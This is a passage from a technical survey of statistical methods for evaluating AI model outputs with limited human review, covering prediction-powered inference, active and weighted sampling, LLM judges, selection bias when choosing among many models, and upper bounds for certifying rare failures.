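As N grows, n falls towards n*(1 − ρ²). With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60. Scoring 2,000 outputs reduces the requirement to 65 reviews, and scoring 400 reduces it to 93. The evaluator has to estimate ρ² beforehand, usually from a pilot study. If the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews give only as much precision as 126 reviews without scores, instead of the intended 200.

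Kim also lets the review rate vary when the judge is better at some kinds of question than others. With 500 outputs of each of two kinds, and ρ² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, the best plan takes 33 reviews of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101.

### The cost of fitting the coefficient

Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced the correction with λ = 1 as prediction-powered inference in 2023. A sequel from the same year, PPI++, estimates the best λ from the labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that survey statisticians already had equivalent methods, called the difference estimator and the generalized regression estimator. They also examine the claim in PPI++ that fitting λ always improves on using labels alone. The claim holds for the variance in the limit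 of many labels, but with few labels the error in the fitted λ can outweigh the benefit of the scores.

Mani and colleagues calculate the exact variance when the evaluator uses cross-fitting:

1. Split the labels at random into two halves.
2. Fit λ on the first half and use it to correct the estimate from the second.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Average the two estimates.

Each λ is independent of the labels it corrects, so the estimate is unbiased at every sample size. Its variance is the variance from using labels alone, minus the reduction from the scores, plus two added terms. One added term comes from error in the estimated covariance between labels and scores, and the other comes from dependence between the two halves. The reduction shrinks as 1/n and the added terms shrink as 1/n², so the added terms matter mainly when there are few labels.

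The formula assumes independent draws and a known mean and variance of the scores. Uniform draws with replacement from a fully scored pool meet both conditions. For the two judges above, the formula gives the following variances, again relative to using no scores.

| Reviews | Weak judge, fitted λ | Strong judge, fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 101% | 61% |
| 50 | 85% | 35% |
| 200 | 77% | 23% |
| Best λ known in advance | 75% | 19% |

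With 20 reviews, using the weak judge makes the estimate slightly worse. For the strong judge, setting λ = 1 gives 20% at every sample size, which is better than fitting λ, even with 200 reviews. So when past experience shows that a judge is accurate, setting λ in advance can work better than fitting it to the current labels.

If labels and scores are normally distributed, cross-fitting with n reviews helps only if their correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 reviews and 0.21 for 50. This threshold is too low when failures are rare, since the weak judge has a correlation of 0.5 and doesn't help at 20 reviews. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, cross-fitting multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2).

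Fitting λ on all the labels avoids splitting them but introduces a bias that shrinks as 1/n. For the weak judge, the formula of Mani and colleagues puts the estimate 1.5 percentage points too low with 20 reviews and 0.15 points too low with 200. The usual variance estimate also treats the fitted λ as known, so it is always smaller than the variance estimate without scores, even if the scores are useless. On protein-structure data with a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals with about the same coverage as labels alone.

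### What happens to the guaranteed margin

Using the best coefficient λ multiplies the variance by exactly 1 − ρ², but concentration bounds don't shrink in proportion to the variance. With λ = 1, the corrected term l_i − f_i lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as that of a loss. The table gives 95% half-widths in percentage points for 200 uniform reviews, assuming the sample variances equal the true ones.

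| Method | No scores | Strong judge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Bernstein, variance known | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Normal approximation | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Correcting the estimate with automatic scores doubles the margin under Hoeffding's bound and halves it under Bernstein's bound, which requires the evaluator to know the variance. The empirical Bernstein bound, which estimates the variance from the data, becomes narrower with the correction only with a larger number of reviews. With 1,200 reviews, its half-width is 3.2 points with the strong judge and 4.3 points without scores. An evaluator who needs a guarantee from a few hundred reviews may therefore get no benefit from a judge that more than halves the width of the asymptotic interval.

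### Reviewing where the score is likely to be wrong

Prediction-powered inference originally used uniform review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined the same correction with unequal inclusion probabilities. If a separate coin flip decides each review, the variance of the estimated pool mean is

(1/N²) Σ (l_i − f_i)² (1 − π_i)/π_i.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson variance with the score's error in place of the loss. Reviews should therefore go to outputs whose scores may be wrong. An output that the judge correctly predicts will fail needs little review, although it would need a lot if the estimate didn't use its score.

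Zrnic and Candès make π_i proportional to an estimate of the error's size. For numerical labels, a second model learns to predict the error from past examples. For pass-or-fail labels with predicted failure probability p, they take the more likely verdict as the prediction and 2 min(p, 1 − p) as its uncertainty. If p is correct and no inclusion probability reaches 1, making π_i proportional to this uncertainty gives the same variance as uniform review with the same correction, for the reason given earlier for draws in proportion to p_i. Making π_i proportional to the square root of the uncertainty would be better.

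On survey, census and protein data, the method reportedly needed over 80% fewer labels in some cases than estimation from labels alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed rule that gives every output a positive probability of review, but the confidence interval in the main result is only asymptotically valid. The basic rule sets no minimum probability, so an output with an uncertainty score of zero is never reviewed, and the proof fails if that score is wrong.

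*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) handles noisy uncertainty estimates by fitting a smooth rule that converts the model's uncertainty into review probabilities, choosing the rule with the lowest variance. Li and colleagues handle the same problem by mixing in uniform sampling.

### When the scores cost money

A score from a large model isn't free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how to split a budget between cheap and expensive ratings when new outputs are easy to generate and the target is the population mean. Let V be the variance of the losses, M the average squared error of the scores, and c the cost of a score divided by the cost of a review. With λ = 1 and the same review probability for every output, the best probability is

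√(c M / (V − M)),

provided that M is below V/(1 + c). Otherwise the scores aren't worth buying and people should review every output.

Suppose a review costs $5 and a score costs $0.05, so c = 0.01. For the strong judge, V is 0.16 and M is 0.032, and the best review probability is 5%. A budget of $1,000 buys 3,333 scores and about 167 reviews, which gives a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. Spending the whole budget on 200 reviews gives a typical error of 2.8 points.

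For the weak judge, M equals V, so its scores fail the rule. They become useful if the evaluator replaces each verdict with the failure rate among outputs that received it, 60% for flagged outputs and 10% for the rest. This lowers M to 0.12 and the typical error to 2.6 points, but the evaluator needs earlier labels to estimate those rates.

If the expected squared error u_i differs between outputs, the best review probability is proportional to √u_i up to a threshold, above which people review every output. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the probabilities to be positive but set no fixed minimum. In their simulations with known error sizes, varying the probability helped only when some outputs were much harder to score than others. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know V, M or u_i at the start, and wrong guesses can waste the budget, although the estimate stays unbiased.

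### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, from July 2026, applies the correction to weighted draws without repeats. With LURE's weights v_t, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ_t v_t (l(I_t) − λ(f(I_t) − f̄)).

The estimator is unbiased for every fixed λ, every n below N and every predictable rule with positive draw probabilities. The draw probabilities combine a small uniform share with a larger share proportional to the square root of the bracketed term's expected square.

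The best λ can't be determined from a single audit, and it depends on the draw probabilities, which themselves depend on λ. The paper therefore suggests fixed values. If the labels and scores contribute similar amounts of variation, the variance is multiplied by 1 + λ² − 2λρ. Setting λ to 1 then reduces the variance if ρ exceeds 0.5, and setting it to 0.5 does so if ρ exceeds 0.25.

The alternative is to estimate a coefficient that makes the corrected losses as small as possible across the pool, and to update it after every 100 labels, say. This introduces a bias that disappears only in the limit of many labels. The coefficient minimizes an upper limit on the variance,

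(1/(βn)) × (N/(N − n + 1)) × (average squared corrected loss),

where every draw probability is at least β/N. The variance limit for a fixed λ holds at any sample size, so Chebyshev's inequality could turn it into a guaranteed interval if the evaluator had a limit on the corrected losses. The intervals in the paper are asymptotic, under conditions much like those for Pro-Active Inference.

The experiments used up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions on four regression datasets and two sets of photographs. The method had a lower median squared error than uniform sampling, LURE alone and estimates based only on predicted losses, with two exceptions. The estimates based only on predicted losses were sometimes better at very small budgets, and on one photograph set λ = 1 did no better than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling beat LURE alone on both photograph sets, probably because the model that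 guided the draws predicted the losses badly. Correcting the losses made the estimate less sensitive to bad predictions.

The nominal 90% intervals reached their stated coverage with no more labels than the competing methods needed. But the method's intervals fell far short of their stated coverage on the card-fraud pool in the previous section.

### A judge no better than the model it judges

When a new model is better than any available judge, using human labels to correct the judge's scores can at most halve the number of labels needed, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Their theorem assumes that people and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts, that the outputs people label are chosen uniformly at random, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but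 no more often than the model succeeds.

The limit depends on how many of the judge's flags are false. Let a be the share of outputs on which the model fails, φ the share the judge flags, and r the share of flags that are correct.

1. The judge's false flags make up a share (1 − r)φ of all outputs and its missed failures a − rφ. Together they come to a + (1 − 2r)φ.
2. If the judge errs at least as often as the model fails, this total is at least a, so r is at most 1/2. At least half of the flags are false.
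3. The squared correlation between flags and failures is φ(r − a)² / (a(1 − a)(1 − φ)), which grows with φ. The correct flags can't outnumber the failures, so φ is at most a/r.
4. If flagged outputs fail more often than average, substituting φ = a/r shows that ρ² is at most (r − a)/(1 − a), and hence at most (1/2 − a)/(1 − a).

This limit on ρ² is always below 1/2. With the best correction, each label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without scores, which is at most 2(1 − a), where a is the model's failure rate. For a model with a 20% failure rate, the maximum is 1.6, stricter than the general factor of two. If flagged outputs fail less often than average, the same limit on ρ² holds because the judge is assumed to be right at least half the time.

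Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator using the same uniform labels and pass-or-fail verdicts has a lower variance than the correction with the best λ. For judges that give probabilities, they prove the factor-of-two limit only for the correction itself, and the agreement condition applies to the recalibrated scores. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

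They calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings, and the factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B as well. Most factors on MMLU were well below two.

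The theorem doesn't cover selective review. In the earlier pool, where a check flags 10% of the outputs and 6.8% fail, the check is wrong about 6.8% of the outputs, so it only just meets the theorem's condition. Under uniform review, the best correction makes each label worth 1.49 uncorrected ones. Neyman allocation between flagged and unflagged outputs made 200 labels as informative as 409 uniform ones, just over twice as many. Larger reductions in the number of reviews are also possible when judging an output is much easier than producing it.

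### Does the correction add anything to score groups?

In that pool, the best correction under uniform review has a typical error of 1.46 percentage points. Grouping the outputs by the check's verdict and reviewing each group in proportion to its size gives the same error. Both methods remove the variation between flagged and unflagged outputs, and the score provides no further information within each group.

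In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether a correction can help more when the scores are real. They used four datasets in which every output had a human verdict, and revealed each verdict only when a method selected that output for review.

| Dataset | Pool | Human verdict | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 pairs of responses | Which response is better | Mistral or Qwen as judge |
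| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 pairs | Which response is better | Mistral or Qwen as judge |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 pairs | Which response is better | Mistral or Qwen as judge |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS, an automatic check of the evidence |

The reference method divides the outputs into ten groups by score, separately within any natural groups such as task types. It labels a quarter of the outputs, drawn from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the labels without using the scores again. The next table gives squared errors relative to this reference. The preference column covers eight comparisons, including a contrast between two groups of opponents in Chatbot Arena.

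| Method | Preference datasets | AttributedQA systems |
|---|---|---|
| No score groups | 1.07–1.62 | About 1.5–3 for most |
| Score groups and the best fixed correction | 0.965–0.990 | 0.947–0.985 |
| Score groups and a fitted correction, stabilized | 1.001–1.005 | 0.975–1.004 |
| Score groups and unequal allocation based on scores | 0.929–1.039 | 0.505–1.717 |

After outputs were grouped by score, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only 1.00–5.27%, even though Liu and colleagues calculated its coefficients from the complete labels. Evaluators without complete labels have to fit the coefficients, and on the preference datasets the error added by fitting cancelled the gain. More flexible corrections did no better. Without score groups, a fitted correction reduced the error on the preference datasets by 5% to 38%. Scores are therefore useful, but grouping by score already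 provides most of their benefit.

Unequal allocation had larger effects, both good and bad. It halved the squared error for one AttributedQA system and raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, nearly all the scores in the top group were close to 1, but only 77% of those answers had adequate support. Because the judge was confident in these answers, the group's allocation fell from 25 labels to five.

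Liu and colleagues then used a pilot to guide the allocation, spending at least a fifth of the label budget on it. The results depended heavily on how the pilot labels were combined with the later ones. Of two unbiased methods, one beat the reference for none of the 19 AttributedQA systems and the other for one. Averaging all the labels in each group beat it for 14, but introduced bias of up to 1.83 percentage points, because a group's pilot results affect how many more labels it receives. Allocating labels from the scores alone, with the same averaging, did better than the pilot-guided allocation for all 19 systems.

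An allocation halfway between the learned and score-only ones had a lower squared error than the score-only allocation for 17 of the 19, by a median of 7%. On the preference datasets, it helped in only one of eight comparisons.

With a limit of 250 labels, a version of active statistical inference that strictly enforced the limit beat the reference for seven of the 19 systems. The robust version by Li and colleagues, adapted to a finite pool, beat the reference for four systems, although it beat its own control, which used the same pilot followed by uniform sampling, for 18. Comparing an active method only with uniform sampling can therefore greatly overstate its usefulness, since a simpler method can use the same scores. The robust method controls only the expected number of labels and exceeded 250 in about 48% of runs, but comparing both methods at equal label use did not change the counts.

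The compromise allocation had lower squared error, but its intervals were unreliable. On AttributedQA, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88.09–93.54% of runs, depending on the system, compared with 93.75–95.08% for the score-only allocation. With the fully learned allocation, coverage fell as low as 75.24%.

Bias explains only part of the low coverage. The fully learned allocation still had coverage of 84.97–92.99% with one of the unbiased ways of combining the labels. The variance estimate was also unbiased, but only because a few very large estimates offset many that were too small. Its median was only 55–75% of the true variance, so most intervals were too narrow. When Liu and colleagues replaced the estimated variance with one calculated from the complete labels, coverage rose to about 94–95%.

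They recommend starting with five to ten score groups and proportional allocation, and using fewer groups when labels are scarce. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, using ten groups for each of the four task types left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each. Using five groups per type gave a smaller error with the Qwen judge.

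## Can the same reviews be used to choose among many models?

Evaluators often want to know which of several models, prompts or thresholds fails least. They can estimate each one's failure rate from the same set of reviews, but the bounds so far apply only to a model chosen before the reviews. The lowest estimate is usually low partly by chance, so it tends to understate that model's failure rate. Evaluators can allow for this by using wider intervals that cover every candidate at once, or by collecting new labels for the selected model.

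### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose K models each fail on exactly 20% of a pool, and an evaluator reviews 200 uniformly drawn outputs from each. Each estimated failure rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The table shows what happens when the evaluator picks the model with the lowest estimate, assuming the estimation errors are independent and roughly normal.

| Candidates | Winner's average estimate | Chance that the winner's 95% interval misses 20% |
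|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 22% |
| 100 | 12.9% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10.8% | Over 99% |

If the models really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ_K the average maximum of K standard normal values (1.54 for K = 10). On fresh test items, the best-measured candidate's score is too good by an average of

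(1 − h²) σ κ_K.

If the true failure rates of ten models have a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement error is again 2.8 points, the model with the best measured rate appears 5.3 points better than average but is really only 1.8 points better. Accepting a change only when it seems to help adds to the bias. If a change raises the failure rate by one point and is measured with a standard deviation of one point, the error averages zero over all measurements but 1.5 points in the change's favor over those in which it appears to help.

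Leaderboards have this problem even though they score every model on every question. Their scores contain no review error, but the questions are only a sample, and the top model may have been lucky with them. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 173 models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It estimates that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

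Their correction repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranks the models on it, and measures how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales the average excess to the full number of tasks. When they chose the winner on half the tasks and checked it on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Its theory is asymptotic and assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability.

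### One bound for the whole candidate set

The union bound gives a guarantee at any sample size. By this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if each of K intervals misses its target with probability at most δ/K, all K contain their targets with probability at least 1 − δ. The errors don't have to be independent, so the evaluator can use the same reviews for every candidate.

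In Hoeffding's inequality, replacing δ by δ/K changes the half-width to

ε = (1/τ) √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

The number of candidates appears only inside the logarithm. The table gives results for uniform draws at 95% confidence.

| Candidates | Half-width with 1,200 labels | Widening | Labels for a half-width of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 1 | 738 |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 1.27 | 1,199 |
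| 100 | 5.9 points | 1.50 | 1,659 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 1.69 | 2,120 |

The winner's interval is now valid because all the intervals hold at once, including whichever one the evaluator ends up reporting. The choice is also nearly optimal. Let k̂ be the candidate with the lowest estimate and k* the one with the lowest true failure rate. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, then

θ(k̂) ≤ θ̂(k̂) + ε ≤ θ̂(k*) + ε ≤ θ(k*) + 2ε.

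The middle step holds because k̂ has the lowest estimate. The chosen candidate is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best. The factor is 2 because the best candidate may look up to ε worse than it is while the chosen one looks up to ε better. With 1,000 candidates and 1,200 labels, 2ε is 13 points, so the guarantee rules out a very bad choice but can't distinguish between candidates of similar quality.

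Normal intervals need a larger correction. For 1,000 candidates, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.06, a factor of 2.07. Coverage then depends on the far tails, where the normal approximation is least reliable.

Bernstein's inequality can give each candidate a confidence interval whose width depends on that candidate's variance. With 100 candidates, 1,200 uniform labels and known variances, the half-width is 2.8 points for a model that fails 5% of the time and 4.9 points for one that fails 20% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives 5.9 points for both. If the evaluator has to estimate the variances, the empirical version of Bernstein's bound gives half-widths of 4.4 and 6.6 points. The empirical bound therefore helps mainly with the good candidates, which are usually the ones that matter.

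### The list must come before the labels

The union bound counts every candidate the evaluator could have chosen. Suppose someone reads the labelled questions and writes a prompt that contains their answers. The prompt makes no mistakes on those questions, but it may be no better than the others on the rest of the pool. Counting it as one more candidate doesn't make the bound valid, because different labels would have led to a different prompt, which the bound would also have to count.

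A search can use the labels if it stays within a list fixed in advance. If a program assembles prompts from three parts with ten options each, all 1,000 possible prompts count toward K, even if the program tries only 50. When nobody can list the possibilities, the evaluator needs fresh labels for the final check, where K is 1 because the winner is a single fixed model.

Checking the winner on fresh labels can be worthwhile even when the list of candidates is fixed. With 1,000 candidates and 1,200 labels, the union bound gives the winner a 95% Hoeffding interval with a half-width of 6.6 points. Choosing the winner with 600 labels and checking it with the other 600 reduces the half-width to 5.5 points. At this confidence level, an equal split gives a narrower interval whenever there are more than 40 candidates, but the choice of winner then rests on half as many labels.

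Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use held-out items more than once. After a prompt search ends, they freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a separate pool of test items in two. In each split, they use one part to set a weight for each prompt and the other to score the weighted shortlist. They then average the results across splits and compute asymptotic confidence intervals, treating the shortlist as fixed.

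The weights in their main experiments are proportional to e^s, where s is a prompt's score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores 0.1 higher than another gets only 1.105 times the weight, so the result is close to the shortlist's average performance, which may be well below that of its best prompt. Their theory also covers weights that favour the best prompt more strongly, but always choosing the top scorer requires an extra condition.

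### Answer keys and verdicts on one model's text

For a multiple-choice question, the label is the correct answer, which determines the loss of every candidate model, so the 2,120 labels in the table are enough for all 1,000 models. When a reviewer judges text that a model wrote, the verdict applies only to that text. The same guarantee would then take 2.1 million verdicts, unless several models wrote the same thing.

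When each model needs its own verdicts, comparing the models roughly and then measuring the winner more precisely takes fewer verdicts than measuring every model precisely. Reviewing 200 outputs from each of ten models and then 738 fresh outputs from the winner takes 2,738 verdicts and estimates the winner's quality with a margin of error of 5 points. Reviewing all ten models to that precision takes 11,990.

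### Estimating the difference directly

To find out which of two models is better, the evaluator can estimate the difference between their failure rates from shared questions. Let d_i be model A's loss on question i minus model B's. If draw t lands on question I_t, the weighted difference

d(I_t) / (N q(I_t))

averages θ_A − θ_B. Questions on which both models succeed or both fail contribute nothing.

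Suppose A fails on 20% of the questions and B on 18%, including 4% where only A fails and 2% where only B fails. Under uniform draws, the variance of d is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. With separate samples for the two models, the variances would add up to 0.3076, about five times as much. The typical error of the estimated difference is 0.7 percentage points with 1,200 shared draws and 1.6 points with 1,200 separate draws for each model.

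Pairing hardly tightens Hoeffding's bound, because d ranges from −1 to 1. Its half-width for the difference is 7.8 points, compared with 2.0 from Bernstein's inequality if the variance is known.

The evaluator needs far fewer labels if some differences are known without them. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, compare an old and a new version of a model and note that the difference is zero wherever both give the same final answer. If A and B give the same answer on 90% of questions, the evaluator can draw only from the other 10% and multiply the average difference by 0.1. With 300 labels, Hoeffding's half-width is then 1.6 points. This works only if the verdict depends only on the final answer.

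Zhou and colleagues use betting tests to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a chosen tolerance. The probability of a wrong decision stays below a set level no matter when labelling stops. An automatic judge predicts each difference, and human labels correct the predictions.

They also show that Neyman allocation can be a poor choice for betting. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a question correctly. Neyman allocation rarely selects this question because its expected variance is small. But if only the old version were right, the label would carry a large weight. As in the financial audits, this possibility means every bet has to stay small, even if no such label ever appears. Their rule therefore selects each question with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. In simulations,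 a more accurate judge (99.9% instead of 93.3%) increased both the number of labels that Neyman allocation required and the advantage of their method.

To compare many models, the evaluator can apply the union bound to every pair. A thousand models form 499,500 pairs, but Hoeffding's half-width for a difference is only 26% larger than it would be for 1,000 comparisons.

### Drawing the items that separate the candidates

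*Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to choose which items to label when the aim is to compare systems. The systems are search engines that rank documents for a set of queries. A label is the relevance u_i of one document to one query, so it applies to every system that returned the document for that query. System S gives the document a smaller weight w_S(i) the lower it ranks it, and the system's score is Σ w_S(i) u_i.

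For two systems, each draw contributes

u_i (w_1(i) − w_2(i)) / q(i)

to the estimated difference. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for single models shows that the variance is lowest when q(i) is proportional to u_i |w_1(i) − w_2(i)|, with a guess in place of the unknown relevance. An older rule used the systems' average weight instead of the difference.

Suppose the weight is 1/log₂(1 + rank), as in the tested score. A document ranked first by one system and third by the other has weights of 1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.5. For a document ranked 50th and 100th, the difference is 0.026. If the two documents seem equally relevant, the new rule draws the first one 19 times as often as the second, while the old rule draws it less than five times as often. The old rule draws a document most often when both systems rank it first, even though such a document doesn't affect the difference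 between their scores.

To compare k systems with a baseline, the best rule replaces the absolute difference with the square root of the summed squared differences from the baseline. To rank k systems, the rule uses their average weight as the baseline. Schnabel and colleagues calculated the variances for simulated recommendations and for systems from TREC-8, a search competition. They deliberately compared systems of similar quality.

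| Aim | Variance on simulated data, old and new rule | Variance on TREC-8, old and new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two systems | 2.15, 0.24 | 6.60, 1.45 |
| Compare four systems with a baseline | 1.31, 0.18 | 15.08, 6.82 |
| Rank five systems | 0.86, 0.11 | 38.64, 12.40 |

The old rule needs two to nine times as many draws for the same precision. The estimates are unbiased at every sample size, but the coverage of the confidence intervals is guaranteed only asymptotically.

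The same argument applies to models scored with a shared answer key. The best probability of drawing a question is proportional to the square root of the expected sum of squared differences between each model's loss on that question and the models' average loss on it. If the evaluator expects half of 100 models to fail on one question and only one model to fail on another, they should draw the first question about five times as often as the second.

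Labels chosen for one comparison can be nearly useless for another. Suppose an evaluator sets the draw probabilities for model A, and model B fails only on items at the floor, which is 0.05 times the uniform probability. If B fails on 6.8% of the pool, its estimate from 200 draws has a typical error of 8.2 points, compared with 1.8 under uniform sampling. With a floor of 0.5 times the uniform probability, the error would be at most 2.6 points. The floor limits the variance for every candidate, including models that don't exist yet. Schnabel and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which adding a larger constant to every draw probability makes the labels more reusable but less efficient for the current systems.

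### Infinite candidate sets

A threshold for releasing outputs can take any value between 0 and 1, but K is finite for a fixed pool because thresholds that release the same outputs count as one candidate. A list of N outputs sorted by score can be cut in at most N + 1 ways, so K is at most N + 1. For a pool of 10,000 outputs and 1,200 uniform labels, the union bound gives a half-width of 7.3 points for all thresholds at once.

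More flexible rules can divide the pool in many more ways. The VC dimension d of a set of rules is the size of the largest group of outputs that the rules can divide in every possible way. When N is at least d, the rules can divide a pool of N outputs in at most (eN/d)^d ways. With d = 10, the half-width in the same example is 18.6 points, so flexible rules need many more labels.

Rademacher complexity is a more refined measure, and it also works when the target is the population mean. Give each draw a random sign ξ_t, either +1 or −1, and let X_t(k) be candidate k's weighted loss. The complexity is the average, over signs and draws, of

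max_k (1/n) Σ_t ξ_t X_t(k),

with the least upper bound in place of the maximum if no maximum exists. It is large if some candidate's losses always happen to match the random signs, which means that the set is flexible enough to contain a lucky winner.

The bound of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues replaces the log K term with twice this complexity. It also depends on the largest weight and the average squared weight, as for a single model. Further terms account for errors in estimated weights and disappear when the evaluator knows the sampling probabilities. For a finite set of K models, the complexity is at most √(2M ln K / n), where M is the average squared weight of a draw, so the bound again depends on the logarithm of K.

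### Finding the best model with few evaluations

The union bound treats all candidate models alike, but a few labels may be enough to show that a model is bad. Methods for identifying the best model therefore shift labeling effort to the leading candidates as results come in.

Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, apply this idea to benchmarks with an answer key, where the main cost is running the models. Their method, PULSE, repeats four steps:

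1. Predict each model's result on every question it hasn't answered, using a factor model like the one in Factorized Active Querying.
2. Pick the model with the highest value of estimated accuracy plus √(a/s), where s is the number of questions it has answered and a is a constant. The second term favours models with few results.
3. Run that model on a random batch of new questions.
4. Update its estimate, correcting the predictions with the observed errors.

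As in Pro-Active Inference, the correction keeps each one-step estimate unbiased. In tests with 2,200 models on two sets of benchmark questions, PULSE found the best model 95% of the time with up to 46% fewer runs than the same procedure needed without predictions. Treating the predictions as real results did worse than ignoring them.

Tolochinsky and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice that holds at any sample size. Because the number of questions each model answers depends on the results, they apply the union bound to every model and every possible number of answers. But the bound gives no guarantee at the setting used in the experiments, a = 1, because the term for a single model after one answer is already at least 1.72 and a probability can't exceed 1. The 46% saving is therefore an empirical result.

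Other methods reduce the number of labels instead of runs. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a reference answer for the question on which the likely best models disagree most, then uses it to score all the models. Across 23 datasets, the method needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model. It picks questions by a fixed rule rather than at random, so there are no sampling probabilities to use as a correction. The scores on the selected questions therefore don't estimate failure rates on the pool, and none of the bounds above applies to the choice of model.

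*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which people must judge each system's own text. An automatic judge scores every output, and each output has a known probability of being sent for human review, which is higher where the judge seems unreliable. Ao and colleagues prove that judge scores alone can't guarantee the right choice if the judge's errors favour some systems over others. For example, suppose A fails 10% of the time and B 12%, but the judge misses a third of B's failures and none of A's. B then appears to fail only 8% of the time, and collecting more scores strengthens the evidence for the wrong system.

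Their method uses weighted human verdicts to correct the judge and stops when confidence sequences separate the best system from the rest. The probability of choosing the wrong system is below δ, regardless of when the method stops. In a test on customer-support tickets, it found the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by 90%. The guarantee assumes a steady stream of new cases from one source, so it applies to the population mean rather than the mean of a fixed pool.

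## Can selective review certify that failures are rare?

Before releasing a model, an evaluator may need to show that its failure rate is below some small threshold. Using a detector to direct reviewers to likely failures makes the estimated rate more accurate, but it helps much less with establishing an upper bound on the rate. The bound has to allow for failures the detector missed, and only reviews of unflagged outputs provide evidence about those.

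Suppose a pool of a million outputs contains 100 failures, a rate of 0.01%. A detector flags 1,000 outputs, of which 90 are failures, so the other 10 failures are among the 999,000 unflagged outputs. The evaluator doesn't know any of these failure counts and can review only 1,000 outputs.

### The zero-failure limit

A uniform sample of 1,000 outputs contains 0.1 failures on average and has a 90% chance of containing none. The normal interval then has zero width, but the evaluator can still rule out high failure rates, because they would make such a sample unlikely. If the rate is r, n uniform draws with replacement find no failures with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives the upper limit

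U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

If the true failure rate is above the limit U, the chance of finding no failures is below δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so U is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. If 1,000 reviews find no failures, U is 0.30%, or 2,991 failures in the pool, about 30 times the true number.

This limit holds at every sample size. It also remains valid when outputs are sampled without replacement, because that makes a sample with no failures slightly less likely. If reviewers find failures, the same reasoning gives a higher limit, the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is 0.47% after one failure in 1,000 reviews and 0.63% after two. With no failures in 1,000 reviews, one-sided versions of the earlier bounds are much looser, at 3.9% for Hoeffding and 0.86% for empirical Bernstein. Those bounds cover any loss between 0 and 1, whereas the zero-failure limit uses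 the exact probabilities for pass-or-fail verdicts.

*SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many records match a description. It uses δ = 0.1, which gives an upper limit of 2.3/n when a sample contains no matches. An interface can then show "fewer than" that limit instead of zero.

Unequal draw probabilities can loosen the upper limit on the failure rate r. If each of the N outputs has a draw probability of at least τ/N, each draw has at least a τr chance of selecting a failure, and the limit after n draws without a failure is about 3/(τn). With τ = 0.5, the limit is about 6/n, twice what it would be with equal probabilities.

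### A better estimate with a weaker certificate

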